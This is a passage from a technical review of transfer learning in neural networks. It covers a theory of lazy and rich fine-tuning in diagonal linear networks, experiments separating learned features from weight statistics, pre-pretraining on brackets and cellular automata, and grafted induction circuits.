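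Lazy fine-tuning can succeed with few examples if the pre-trained features suit the task, but it generalises poorly if they do not. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) hypothesises that language models learn lazily during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If so, this training mainly helps with problems that suit the features a model already has.

According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), small training steps keep fine-tuning lazy, while large ones push it towards rich learning. In the paper's simplified network, large steps also erased many features that pre-training had used but the new task did not need.

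### What a reused feature costs

Anguita and colleagues worked out the effect of pre-training exactly for a *diagonal linear network*. In this network, each input feature x_d has its own first-layer weight w_d and output weight v_d. Its coefficient is their product, β_d = w_d v_d, and the output is the sum of all β_d x_d. (The full version has two such pathways per feature, so that coefficients can be positive or negative.)

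The network can only represent linear functions, but it does not learn like an ordinary linear model. If g_d is the rate at which the error changes with β_d, training in very small steps gives

dw_d/dt = −g_d v_d and dv_d/dt = −g_d w_d,

and therefore

dβ_d/dt = −g_d (w_d² + v_d²).

Features with larger weights learn faster. If the sum w_d² + v_d² hardly changes during training, learning is lazy. If the sum grows as the network uses a feature, the features that are ahead learn even faster, and the network tends to rely on only a few.

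Anguita and colleagues first train the network on one task until it fits the data perfectly. They then keep the first-layer weights, adding together those of each feature's two pathways, and reset every output weight to a single value γ. The two pathways now cancel, so the network outputs zero for every input when fine-tuning starts. Only the size of the first-layer weights still depends on the first task.

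Their theorem states that, of all the coefficients that fit the new data, fine-tuning reaches those with the smallest total cost. The cost of giving a feature the coefficient z is

q_k(z) = (√k/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k)],

where arcsinh(u) = ln(u + √(u² + 1)). The number k differs between features, and a larger k means a lower cost:

k_d = [2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²)) + γ²]².

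Here b_d is the feature's coefficient at the end of pre-training, and c is the overall scale of the weights before pre-training. λ compares the sizes of the two layers' weights before pre-training. It is close to −1 if the output weights are much larger than the first-layer weights, 0 if they are equal in size, and close to 1 if the first-layer weights are much larger.

With c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, the formula gives these costs:

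| Feature | k | Cost of a coefficient of 1 | Cost of a coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training used it at strength 1 | 4.08 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pre-training did not use it | 0.0016 | 1.81 | 4.31 |

The penalty on a coefficient of 1 is about eight times as large for the unused feature. Suppose the network again has a single example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the label 1, and pre-training used only the first feature. The slope of the penalty is ½ arcsinh(2z/√k), and it must be the same for both features where the total penalty is smallest, so the ratio of the coefficients is √4.08 to √0.0016, or about 50 to 1. The old feature gets a coefficient of 0.98 and the new one gets 0.02. But if a second example shows that the old feature is irrelevant, the new feature gets the full coefficient of 1 despite its larger penalty.

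Pre-training therefore favors reused features without ruling out new ones, which is a soft bias in Wilson's sense. This bias can disappear when c is large. With c = 100 instead of 0.01, the two penalties are almost identical, and the single example gives each feature a coefficient of about 0.5, as it would without pre-training.

### Four regimes

The shape of the penalty on a coefficient also affects the solution. If the penalty is proportional to the coefficient's square, splitting the coefficient equally between two equivalent features halves the total. If it is proportional to the coefficient itself, splitting doesn't reduce the total, so the penalty doesn't push the network to rely on many features. In the table of penalties, doubling the coefficient multiplies the penalty by 3.5 for the old feature, which is nearly quadratic, and by 2.4 for the new one, which is closer to proportional.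 One network can therefore learn lazily with its old features and more richly with new ones.

Anguita and colleagues measure this shape by the *ℓ-order*, the percentage by which the cost rises when the coefficient rises by 1%. It lies between 1 (proportional) and 2 (quadratic). They also define *pre-training dependence*, the percentage by which the cost changes when the feature's pre-trained coefficient b rises by 1%. This lies between −1 and 0. They prove that the sum of the two measures is never below 1, so a network cannot have both the strongest preference for few features and the strongest preference for pre-trained ones. This leads to four regimes:

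| Regime | Cost of a coefficient β, up to scale | Starting weights that produce it | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pre-training | \|β\| | λ near −1, small γ | The new task uses none of the old features |
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | β²/\|b\| | λ near 1, small c and γ | The new task uses exactly the old features |
| Lazy, independent of pre-training | β² | Large c or large γ | None of the three cases compared |
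| Rich, dependent on pre-training | In between | Intermediate λ, small c and γ | The new task uses a few of the old features |

A low λ makes learning richer because pre-training then relies mostly on the output weights and leaves the first-layer weights small. Once the output weights are reset, the network has small weights that must grow during fine-tuning. With λ = −0.999 in the worked example, the penalty is 3.30 for the old feature and 5.26 for the new one, a ratio of only 1.6.

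Anguita and colleagues predicted the error on new cases with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Their predictions agreed with simulations. They also studied pre-training with too little data to learn the first task exactly. In that case, a low λ can help even when both tasks use the same features, because richer learning can correct errors from pre-training.

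### Checks on ResNets and transformers

To find out whether the same choices matter in practical networks, Anguita and colleagues pre-trained an 18-layer ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. They repeated this for 50 random pairs of classes. To imitate a lower λ, they shrank the starting weights in the first layer and the first three of the four main stages, which improved accuracy on new images. Larger starting weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. Shrinking the final classification layer before fine-tuning helped when the number of examples was moderate.

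The researchers also estimated how many independent directions the network's activations vary in. After fine-tuning, the last layer's activations varied in fewer directions than before, and nearly all of these directions came from pre-training. The theory predicts this pattern when learning is rich but depends on pre-training. Smaller early layers also helped when the researchers used another optimiser, split the classes 60/40, or changed the new task to distinguishing two digits in photographs of house numbers.

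The transformer test used a small network pre-trained to give the remainders of sums and products after division by 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned on nine divisors. Smaller starting weights in the embedding layer, which converts each input symbol into numbers, generally lowered the error. Divisors that shared no prime factor with the original three were harder, as one would expect if the network reuses features tied to the original divisors' prime factors.

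These experiments support the direction of the theory's predictions but do not test its formula for the penalty. They did not control how many features the image tasks shared, and differences between some of the scales were not statistically significant. ResNets also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs and so cancels most of the direct effect of changing the weights' size. Shrinking the weights then mainly makes each training step larger relative to them. The benefit in the ResNets may come partly from these larger steps, which also make learning richer.

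### Learned features or well-scaled weights

Pre-training may also help simply by leaving each layer's weights at a size that makes any later training easier, whatever the network has learned. To test this, researchers replace each layer's pre-trained weights with random ones that have the same mean and spread, or shuffle the weights within each layer. Both methods preserve these statistics but destroy the function the network computed.

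An early test in medical imaging suggested that the statistics of pre-trained weights matter a great deal. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) took networks pre-trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned them to detect eye disease in retinal images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. With about 250,000 training images, a 50-layer ResNet scored 96.7% after pre-training and 96.4% when trained from random weights. A convolutional network with about a twentieth as many weights scored 95.8% either way.

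Pre-training helped the ResNet more when there were fewer images. With 10,000 images, it scored 93.3% starting from random weights, 94.4% from random weights with the same statistics as the pre-trained ones, and 94.8% from the pre-trained weights themselves. The statistics alone provided about three-quarters of the small 1.5-point gain, and they also made training faster.

Raghu and colleagues found that the network reused features mainly in its lowest layers. They got the same benefit when they replaced the pre-trained first layer with Gabor filters, which are stripe detectors that people designed using their knowledge of images.

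Three years later, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) showed in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* that this was a special case. They compared the same three kinds of starting weights on five medical datasets. The scores below are for a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer of similar size. The measure varies between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

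| Dataset | Images | ResNet, random | ResNet, statistics | ResNet, pre-trained | Transformer, random | Transformer, statistics | Transformer, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 3,662 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| Skin | about 25,000 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
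| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

The statistics account for most of the ResNet's gain only on lymph node tissue, where the gain is small. On chest X-rays, the ResNet gained almost nothing from pre-training. The statistics account for less than a fifth of the transformer's gain on every dataset. With random starting weights, the transformer did worse than the ResNet on all five datasets, but with pre-training it did better on three. This fits the idea that pre-training supplies assumptions about images that a convolutional network has built in.

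In language, *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022) provides the best-known evidence for the importance of statistics. Wu, Li and Liang used T5-Small, a transformer with 60 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on six tasks and measured how far each alternative closed the gap between random weights and ordinary pre-training on text.

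One alternative was LIME, a set of artificial puzzles about substituting symbols. Each puzzle contains a rule such as A ∗ A + B = C, a list of what each letter stands for, and the result of the substitution. The network receives two of these and must produce the third. In a much simpler task called Set, the network removes repeated symbols, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". LIME closed 67% of the gap on average, Set closed 65%, and copying the input unchanged closed 46%.

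Wu and colleagues then drew random weights with the mean and spread of each part of the Set network. This closed 39% of the gap on average, but the result varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Random weights | Set statistics | Set weights | Text pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 18.9 | 29.4 | 32.8 | 35.8 |
| Converting spoken-style commands to formal queries | 38.6 | 67.3 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
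| Converting factual questions to formal queries | 25.8 | 63.0 | 73.6 | 82.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 16.0 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 77.4 |
| Translating Java to C# | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| Predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 39.0 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 43.5 |

The news scores measure word overlap with a reference summary, and the other scores are percentages of exactly correct answers. The statistics closed more than 60% of the gap on the first three tasks, about a quarter of it on reading comprehension, and none of it on chemical reactions.

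Each attention layer in T5 first multiplies its normalised inputs by adjustable factors, which normally start at 1. Wu and colleagues noticed that these factors were much smaller after synthetic pre-training. Changing only their starting value to 0.2, with everything else left random, raised the summarisation score from 18.9 to 28.2 and the score on spoken-style commands from 38.6% to 56.4%. Smaller factors make attention scores smaller, so the network begins by spreading its attention more evenly.

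A network that improves this much after one change was probably poorly set up for training from random weights. The 39% therefore reflects T5's default starting weights as much as pre-training, and a better-tuned baseline would probably lower it. The other percentages use the same baseline, so they may be too high as well. Ordinary text also remained better for pre-training. Wikipedia closed 77% of the gap in 10,000 steps, more than LIME closed in 30,000.

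Chiang and Yogatama (2023), in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, ran a similar check on *masked language modelling*, in which a network learns to fill in hidden words. They invented a language with two interchangeable words for every meaning. After pre-training, the network had to recognise whether certain meanings appeared in a given order. Networks with shuffled pre-trained weights did only marginally better than networks trained from scratch. Chiang and Yogatama conclude that weight statistics may not explain the benefit of pre-training. Their result shows that the finding of Wu and colleagues is not universal, but it doesn't contradict that finding on real tasks, because it comes from a side experiment on a toy language.

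Newer experiments on *pre-pretraining*, a short phase of training on artificial sequences before ordinary pre-training, mostly suggest that the gains come from learned structure in the weights rather than from the weights' statistics. In Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues' *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training on sequences of balanced brackets raised a small transformer's accuracy from 10% to 98% on a task that required recalling one item from a long list. Shuffling the weights within each layer or adding random noise to them sharply reduced the gains on such tasks. Pushing untrained networks towards the sharply focused attention typical of the pre-trained ones did not reproduce the gains. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) reports that shuffling removed the whole gain in vision transformers.

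The results still vary by task. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), shuffling the weights severely hurt recall and addition, but sorting and language modelling kept more of their gains. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues trained networks to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to leave. They then tested the networks on following a chain of up to four links through a jumbled list of pairs. Shuffled weights and random weights with matching statistics both gave some of the benefit, but much less than the intact weights did.

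The diagonal network suggests why shuffling can be so harmful. What it learned from the first task is stored in which first-layer weights are large. If pre-training used a tenth of the features, a tenth still have large weights after shuffling, but on average only one in ten of these is a feature that pre-training used. The overall scale of the weights is unchanged, but learning now favors mostly the wrong features.

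A network can also gain useful structure without learning anything useful about labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) pre-trained networks on photographs with random labels. The networks then trained faster on other images, even after the researchers allowed for the scale of the weights. The weights had become aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. Shuffling the weights would destroy this alignment, so a loss of performance after shuffling does not prove that the network was reusing a solution to its earlier task.

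If researchers can describe the useful structure, they may be able to write it into the weights by hand. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) introduced a way to do this for attention layers. In pre-trained transformers, the product of the matrices that decide where a position attends often has large positive values on its diagonal. The method starts an untrained network with

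W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ α₁Z₁ + β₁I,

where Z₁ is random, I is the identity matrix and a person chooses α₁ and β₁. This makes each position favour others with similar contents. A similar formula with a negative diagonal sets the matrices that decide what a position passes on. In some small image-recognition tasks, the method raised accuracy by more than 5% without any pre-training, and it gave smaller gains in language.

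In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), researchers first trained a language model with 400 million weights on patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly change according to their neighbours. Mimetic starting weights recovered little of the benefit of this pre-pretraining. They improved the model's later loss on web text marginally at best, even after the researchers searched for good α's and β's. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) extends the approach to the layers between the attention layers, but found that only shifting the average of the first weight matrix helped there. So far, people can write down only a small part of what makes pre-trained weights a good starting point.

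## Training on synthetic sequences before language

Pre-pretraining means training a language model on artificial sequences before training it on text. People choose the structure of these sequences, and so indirectly choose the weights the model has when it starts training on text. Several groups report that models then need less text to learn a language. Others find that the gain disappears with better random starting weights, or once the model has enough text to learn the same things from it alone.

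### Brackets and cellular automata

The idea goes back to *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), in which Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained LSTMs on music, program code or sequences of brackets. They then froze the networks and trained only new word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, on Spanish text. These networks predicted Spanish better than networks first trained on random words. Nested brackets helped about as much as brackets that merely came in pairs, so the benefit did not seem to depend on nesting.

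In the version now common, a transformer starts from random weights and learns next-token prediction on generated sequences, often for only a few hundred steps. The researchers then discard its embeddings and output layer, which belong to the synthetic symbols, and put in random ones for the vocabulary of ordinary text. The other weights carry over, and training on text begins with a fresh learning-rate schedule. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, skip the replacement and carry over all the weights. They compared four artificial languages:

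| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | One type of bracket, and every bracket closes |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | k types, properly nested |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | k types, and different types may cross |
| Copy | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

Suppose a k-Shuffle Dyck sequence begins with ([{. The generator opens another bracket with probability 1/2 and otherwise closes one of the open types at random, so each of the three closing brackets has probability 1/6. To predict these probabilities, a network must track which types are open, which it can do by counting the opening and closing brackets of each type. In k-Dyck, the only closing bracket allowed next is }, so the network must also track the order in which the brackets opened.

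In a *neural* cellular automaton, a small neural network computes each cell's next value from its neighbourhood, for the whole grid at once. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* uses a 12 × 12 grid with ten colours and gives the small network new random weights for every sequence. The researchers cut each grid into 2 × 2 blocks, turned each block into one token and wrote the grids one after another.

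The table shows a miniature version with two rows and a simpler rule. Each cell adds its left neighbour's value to its own and keeps the last digit of the sum. The leftmost cell uses the rightmost cell as its left neighbour.

| Step | Top row | Bottom row | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 0 1 4 | 2 2 5 0 | 3022 1450 |
| 1 | 7 3 1 5 | 2 4 7 5 | 7324 1575 |
| 2 | 2 0 4 6 | 7 6 1 2 | 2076 4612 |

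The first grid is random, so no network can predict it. But a network that infers the rule from the change between the first two grids can predict the third. Because every sequence has a different rule, memorising rules is little use, and the network has to learn to infer them from context.

### The reported gains

Hu and colleagues expected the best artificial language to have hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and to be one that transformers can learn and still handle when sequences get longer. They judged the second property by whether the language can be defined in C-RASP, a restricted programming language that works mainly by counting. C-RASP can define 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck, but not k-Dyck or the copy language.

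Transformers with 160 million weights were trained first on synthetic sequences, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. The bracket language k-Shuffle Dyck led to the lowest loss on text, followed by k-Dyck. The copy language never helped, and random strings made the result worse. k-Shuffle Dyck worked best with 500 training steps, or about 30 million tokens, and training on it for longer gave a higher loss on text. It also worked better than sequences that had the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but didn't follow its rule.

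A billion-weight model trained without brackets finished after 1.63 billion tokens of text. The same size of model trained on brackets first reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, 33% fewer, counting the brackets. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. The improvement in prediction was much smaller. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2% lower perplexity. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small improvement can require a lot more text.

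Training on automata lowered perplexity more than training on brackets. After 164 million automaton tokens and about 9 billion tokens of web text, a model with 1.6 billion weights had a perplexity of 13.82, which was 5.7% lower than the 14.66 it had without the automata. With brackets instead of automata, its perplexity was 14.36. On mathematics and program code, automata lowered perplexity by 4 to 5%. In a model with 3 billion weights, the reduction was still about 6% after 98 billion tokens of educational web text.

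The researchers could also adjust the automata to suit the later text. Web text benefited most from sequences that stayed at least half their original size when compressed with gzip, and code from sequences that shrank to 30–40%. The real web text also compresses less than the code, to 60–70% of its size compared with 32%. This suggests matching the generator's complexity to that of the target data, although two kinds of data are weak evidence for a general rule.

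A first phase with 164 million automaton tokens helped more than one with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. This does not show that a model learns more from automata than from text, because the experiment restarted the optimiser and the learning rate between the two phases. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart made the final loss worse when both phases used text, so they trained their own text control under one continuous schedule.

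### Other languages, tokenisers and random seeds

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested brackets before English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish. They used three model sizes, nested or crossing brackets with 64 or 128 types, and two tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. They ran each combination with three random seeds, and the same combination often gained in one run and lost in another. The results for the smallest models, added up over languages and bracket types, were:

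| Tokeniser | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If every run were equally likely to gain or lose, about 3 of the 24 combinations in each row would gain in all three runs and about 3 would lose in all three. The Llama results are much better than that, so training on brackets probably helped those models. The Gemma results show no clear benefit. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, such as 209. One possible reason for the difference is that the Llama tokeniser keeps these numbers whole while the Gemma tokeniser splits them into digits, which gave the Gemma models a more awkward language to learn.

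English gained most consistently, with seven of its eight combinations improving in every run, compared with 13 of 40 for the other five languages. Riazhskykh and colleagues expected crossing brackets to help more in languages where the links between related words often cross, but they found no stable relationship. They trained their models on only about 655 million tokens of text, so the results concern models with little training.

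### Additive and compute-matched comparisons

In an *additive* comparison, both models train on the same amount of text, but one trains on synthetic sequences first. This tests whether the model learns anything from the synthetic sequences that it does not learn from that amount of text. In a *compute-matched* comparison, both models have the same compute budget C. One uses a fraction α of it on synthetic sequences and the remaining (1 − α)C on text, while the other uses all of it on text. This tests whether synthetic sequences are a better use of compute than more text, or another pass over the same text.

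Hu and colleagues' 33% saving already counts the bracket tokens, so it is close to a compute-matched result in favour of brackets. Their disagreement with Stern and colleagues therefore also comes from the quality of the model without pre-pretraining.

Stern and colleagues repeated one of the automaton experiments with a model of 400 million weights. The original researchers drew the starting embeddings from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and most other weights from one with a standard deviation of 0.02. With these settings, pre-training on automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original experiment. When Stern and colleagues used 0.02 for the embeddings too, the perplexity of the model without automata fell by 9.0%, and the two models became indistinguishable.

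A possible explanation is that very large embeddings leave the small outputs of untrained layers with little effect, while layers already trained on automata produce outputs large enough to matter. The original study looked for an explanation in the starting weights. Random weights that copied simple statistics of the automaton-trained ones gave a perplexity of 17.77, compared with 17.83 for ordinary random weights and 16.32 for the automaton-trained weights. But the study did not test scaling down the embeddings, so its check could not have revealed this problem.

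Stern and colleagues did not retune the automaton phase for the smaller embeddings, so a better-tuned phase might still have helped. Their other additive experiments are fairer in this respect because they tuned each method separately. These experiments used a model with 336 million weights and three ways of setting its starting weights. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, training first on either brackets or automata improved on the best model without them. With a billion tokens, any gain under the best starting weights was within the variation between random seeds, but a gain still appeared under the other two.

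With 50 million tokens of text, the search selected an automaton phase of 500 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.004. With a billion tokens of text, it selected a learning rate of 0.000006 for that phase, so low that the phase can have changed the weights only slightly.

For the compute-matched comparison, Stern and colleagues chose the best model size for each method at three budgets, counted in arithmetic operations. They measured error in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions.

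| Use of the budget | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on text | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| 5% on automata | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| 5% on k-Shuffle Dyck | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| 5% on text from another collection | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |

In the first row, error falls with computation C approximately as C^(−0.052), so a text-only model with 95% of the computation would score about 0.982, 0.926 and 0.876 at the three budgets. The models that used 5% of their computation on synthetic data did slightly worse than this at every budget, so leaving that computation unused would have worked about as well. Using 1% on synthetic data did less harm but had no significant benefit.

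Stern and colleagues also limited the text to 100 million tokens and let the text-only model repeat them. Repetition still beat every synthetic phase. However, the budget of 10¹⁸ operations allowed only about three passes over the text, because the best models had at least 561 million weights. Earlier research they cite found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text. The experiment therefore does not cover the case where pre-pretraining has the most to offer, when a model has repeated its text so often that further passes teach it little.

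### Larger models and benchmark scores

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of text. Working at the same time as Stern and colleagues, they reached a more favourable conclusion, based mainly on the average score across ten benchmarks of reading, science, common sense and word prediction.

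With 21 billion tokens of text, k-Shuffle Dyck raised this average by 0.8 points in models with 500 million weights, 1.4 points in those with a billion and 1.3 points in those with 3 billion. These figures are means over four mixtures of training text. An extra phase of ordinary text changed the average by 0.4 points or less. k-Shuffle Dyck gave no gain with one mixture, OLMo3, at 3 billion weights, and Yamaguchi and colleagues could not identify why. When they varied the contents of another mixture, the gain remained after a thirteenfold increase in mathematics but almost disappeared when they removed all web text.

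In a longer run with 3 billion weights, the model trained on brackets first scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, and the model without the bracket phase scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket phase used about one billion tokens and saved about 21 billion tokens of text, though the exact saving is uncertain because benchmark averages go up and down during training. The model with 7 billion weights gained 0.6 points on average.

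These results are hard to reconcile with the benefit disappearing by a billion tokens, but they do not refute Stern and colleagues. The synthetic phase was added to the text training, most configurations were run only once, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary how the starting weights were set. The control with extra text also restarted the optimiser between phases. By contrast, Stern and colleagues trained a model with 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens, and neither brackets nor automata improved its loss or its benchmark average. Training on brackets may improve an ability that loss on ordinary text hardly reflects, or it may again be compensating for poor starting weights. Repeating the runs at 3 billion weights with several ways of setting the starting weights would help distinguish these explanations.

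### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues thought that brackets prepare a model for grammar. They trained a model on brackets and identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting them. They then trained the whole model on text and switched off the other half of the heads. The remaining heads predicted text and judged grammar better than random halves of the network, so the model had continued to use heads from the bracket phase. All four artificial languages also improved the model's accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability.

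Yamaguchi and colleagues could not confirm the improvement in grammar. They tested 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, and in only one did training on brackets raise BLiMP accuracy by more than its variation between checkpoints. But brackets improved the models' ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage in all 12, and by more than the variation between checkpoints in seven. At 3 billion weights, automata, which have no nesting, raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points, almost as much as brackets.

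Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that useful synthetic tasks teach a model to retrieve a particular item from far back in a sequence. Their main contrast was Set, the task of removing repeated symbols, because it requires only a record of which symbols have appeared. Set had worked well for Wu and colleagues but lowered Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmark average by 7.2 points. The lack of retrieval could explain why Set did not help, but not why it lowered the average so much, and one failed task is weak evidence for their general conclusion.

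Stern and colleagues doubt that models keep much of what they learn in a synthetic phase. In their experiments, the error on brackets, automata and program code began to rise as soon as training on text started. Mixing the same data into every batch preserved these skills but did not significantly improve predictions of text. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) predicts that using synthetic data throughout training leaves a lasting error, and that confining the synthetic data to a separate first phase can reduce it. Experiments in the paper on small language models support this, although their synthetic text came from another language model.

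A model that no longer predicts brackets well may still retain something it learned from training on them, because the weights that handle bracket tokens can change while an attention head continues to perform a more general function.

### Transplanting an induction circuit

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, followed one such job through the change of training data. They trained transformers with 127 million weights on English, German, Turkish, k-Shuffle Dyck or *part-of-speech tags*, which are English texts with every word replaced by its grammatical class. They then replaced the tokeniser, embeddings and output layer, and trained the models on new English text. The table gives perplexity on English after a first phase of 100 million words. Numbers are comparable only within a column, because the tokeniser changes with the amount of text.

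| First phase | 10 million words of text | 30 million | 100 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250.4 | 90.2 | 46.6 | 33.2 |
| English | 137.5 | 70.9 | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| German | 163.4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | |
| Turkish | 157.1 | 78.9 | 48.7 | |
| Part-of-speech tags | 219.4 | 81.1 | 47.2 | |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 242.6 | 82.9 | 44.9 | 32.2 |

After 10 million words, a first phase in English had lowered perplexity by 45%, and one in Turkish, which is unrelated to English, had lowered it by 37%, so most of the early gain cannot come from knowledge of English. The advantage then faded. After 100 million words, the models that had started with German or Turkish were slightly worse than the model with no first phase (negative transfer). After 300 million words, the gain from English was within the variation between seeds, and a first phase on brackets lowered perplexity by 3%. A first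 phase of only one million words of English, German or Turkish raised perplexity by 24% to 51% after 10 or 30 million words of text.

The early advantage tracked the formation of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence. Models first trained on English or part-of-speech tags already had these heads and reused them at the same places in the network. Their lead was greatest while the model without a first phase had none, and it shrank when that model formed its own, after 15 to 30 million words. Models first trained on brackets formed induction heads no earlier than the model without a first phase, so their smaller advantage must have another cause. Training on automata may work through yet another mechanism. Automaton-trained models had about 22 times as many heads that match repeated patterns as untrained models.

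To test whether the circuit causes the gain, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English-trained model, the donor, into a model with random weights. They call this grafting. They also did the reverse, re-drawing the same parts of the donor at random and keeping everything else. After 30 million words of text, they measured how much of the donor's gain each model had:

| Parts | Gain when grafted | Gain left after re-drawing |
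|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and all six of these heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| The six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

The circuit includes the first layer because the previous-token heads, which copy each token's predecessor, depend on it. These heads attend by position alone, which requires a signal that is the same at every position. The first layer's non-attention block supplies that signal. When Fittschen and colleagues replaced the block's output with its average, the previous-token head they examined worked as before, but it stopped working when they set the output to zero.

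They then wrote the circuit into random weights by hand. The hardest part to specify is how a head attends exactly one token back. A head compares a list of numbers from the current position, the query, with a list from each available position, the key. In this architecture both lists consist of 32 pairs, and the network rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. If the query and key are otherwise constant, the attention score depends only on the distance Δ between the two tokens:

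score(Δ) = Σₚ Aₚ cos(θₚΔ − φₚ).

Here θₚ is the rotation speed of pair p, and the weights determine Aₚ and φₚ. Setting φₚ = θₚ for the eight fastest pairs makes each of their terms largest at a distance of Δ = 1. The terms of the 12 slowest pairs hardly change over short distances, so Fittschen and colleagues used them to subtract a nearly constant amount. The combined score is positive at Δ = 1, about zero at Δ = 2 and negative beyond that, so the head attends to the previous token.

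Before any training, the hand-built induction heads already put 74% to 81% of their attention on the correct token in repeated random sequences. After training on 30 million words of text, the model with these heads had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a model with ordinary random weights. Its improvement over random weights was 102% of the donor's. The added weights had the same scale as ordinary random ones, so better scaling cannot explain the result.

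This is good evidence that the early gain came from a specific computation rather than knowledge of English. However, the experiment tested only one small architecture and one amount of text, and the donor model was trained on English, not synthetic sequences. The graft also copied the whole first layer, not just six heads, which brought the total to 7.7% of the model's weights.

The experiment turned a learned bias into a designed one. Mimetic starting weights had recovered little of the automaton gain, but here people could write down a complete computation, although they still needed a trained model to find it. Fittschen and colleagues put the hand-built heads where the donor's were and based several of the heads' settings on measurements of the donor.

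The bias was also temporary, unlike weight tying, which restricts a convolutional network however long it trains. English text contains many repeated patterns, so every model eventually learned to use them, and an early start then made little difference. Building the circuit in advance is most useful when text is scarce, which agrees with Stern and colleagues' additive results.

Choosing a bias through a data generator is less exact than building it into an architecture, because the designer controls the sequences but not what the network learns from them. Hu and colleagues chose brackets for their hierarchical structure, but later experiments suggest that the benefit comes from retrieval instead. The evidence for a small advantage from bracket training after 300 million words comes from a single bracket-trained model. The mechanism behind that advantage is still unknown, so no one can yet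 write a circuit by hand to replace the training.

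## Carrying a language model over to other kinds of data

If predicting text teaches a network general ways of handling sequences, its weights should also help with images, proteins or electricity readings. Experiments since 2021 give some support to this idea, but the size of the benefit depends on which baseline researchers use.

### A frozen language model on images, logic and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, 2021) adapted GPT-2 to seven tasks that do not involve text. They froze its attention and feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, and trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the position embeddings, and the scale and offset of each normalisation step. For CIFAR-10, this was about 107,000 of 124 million weights, or 0.086%. The new layers process each part of the input separately, so information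 can pass between parts of an image only through attention learned from text.

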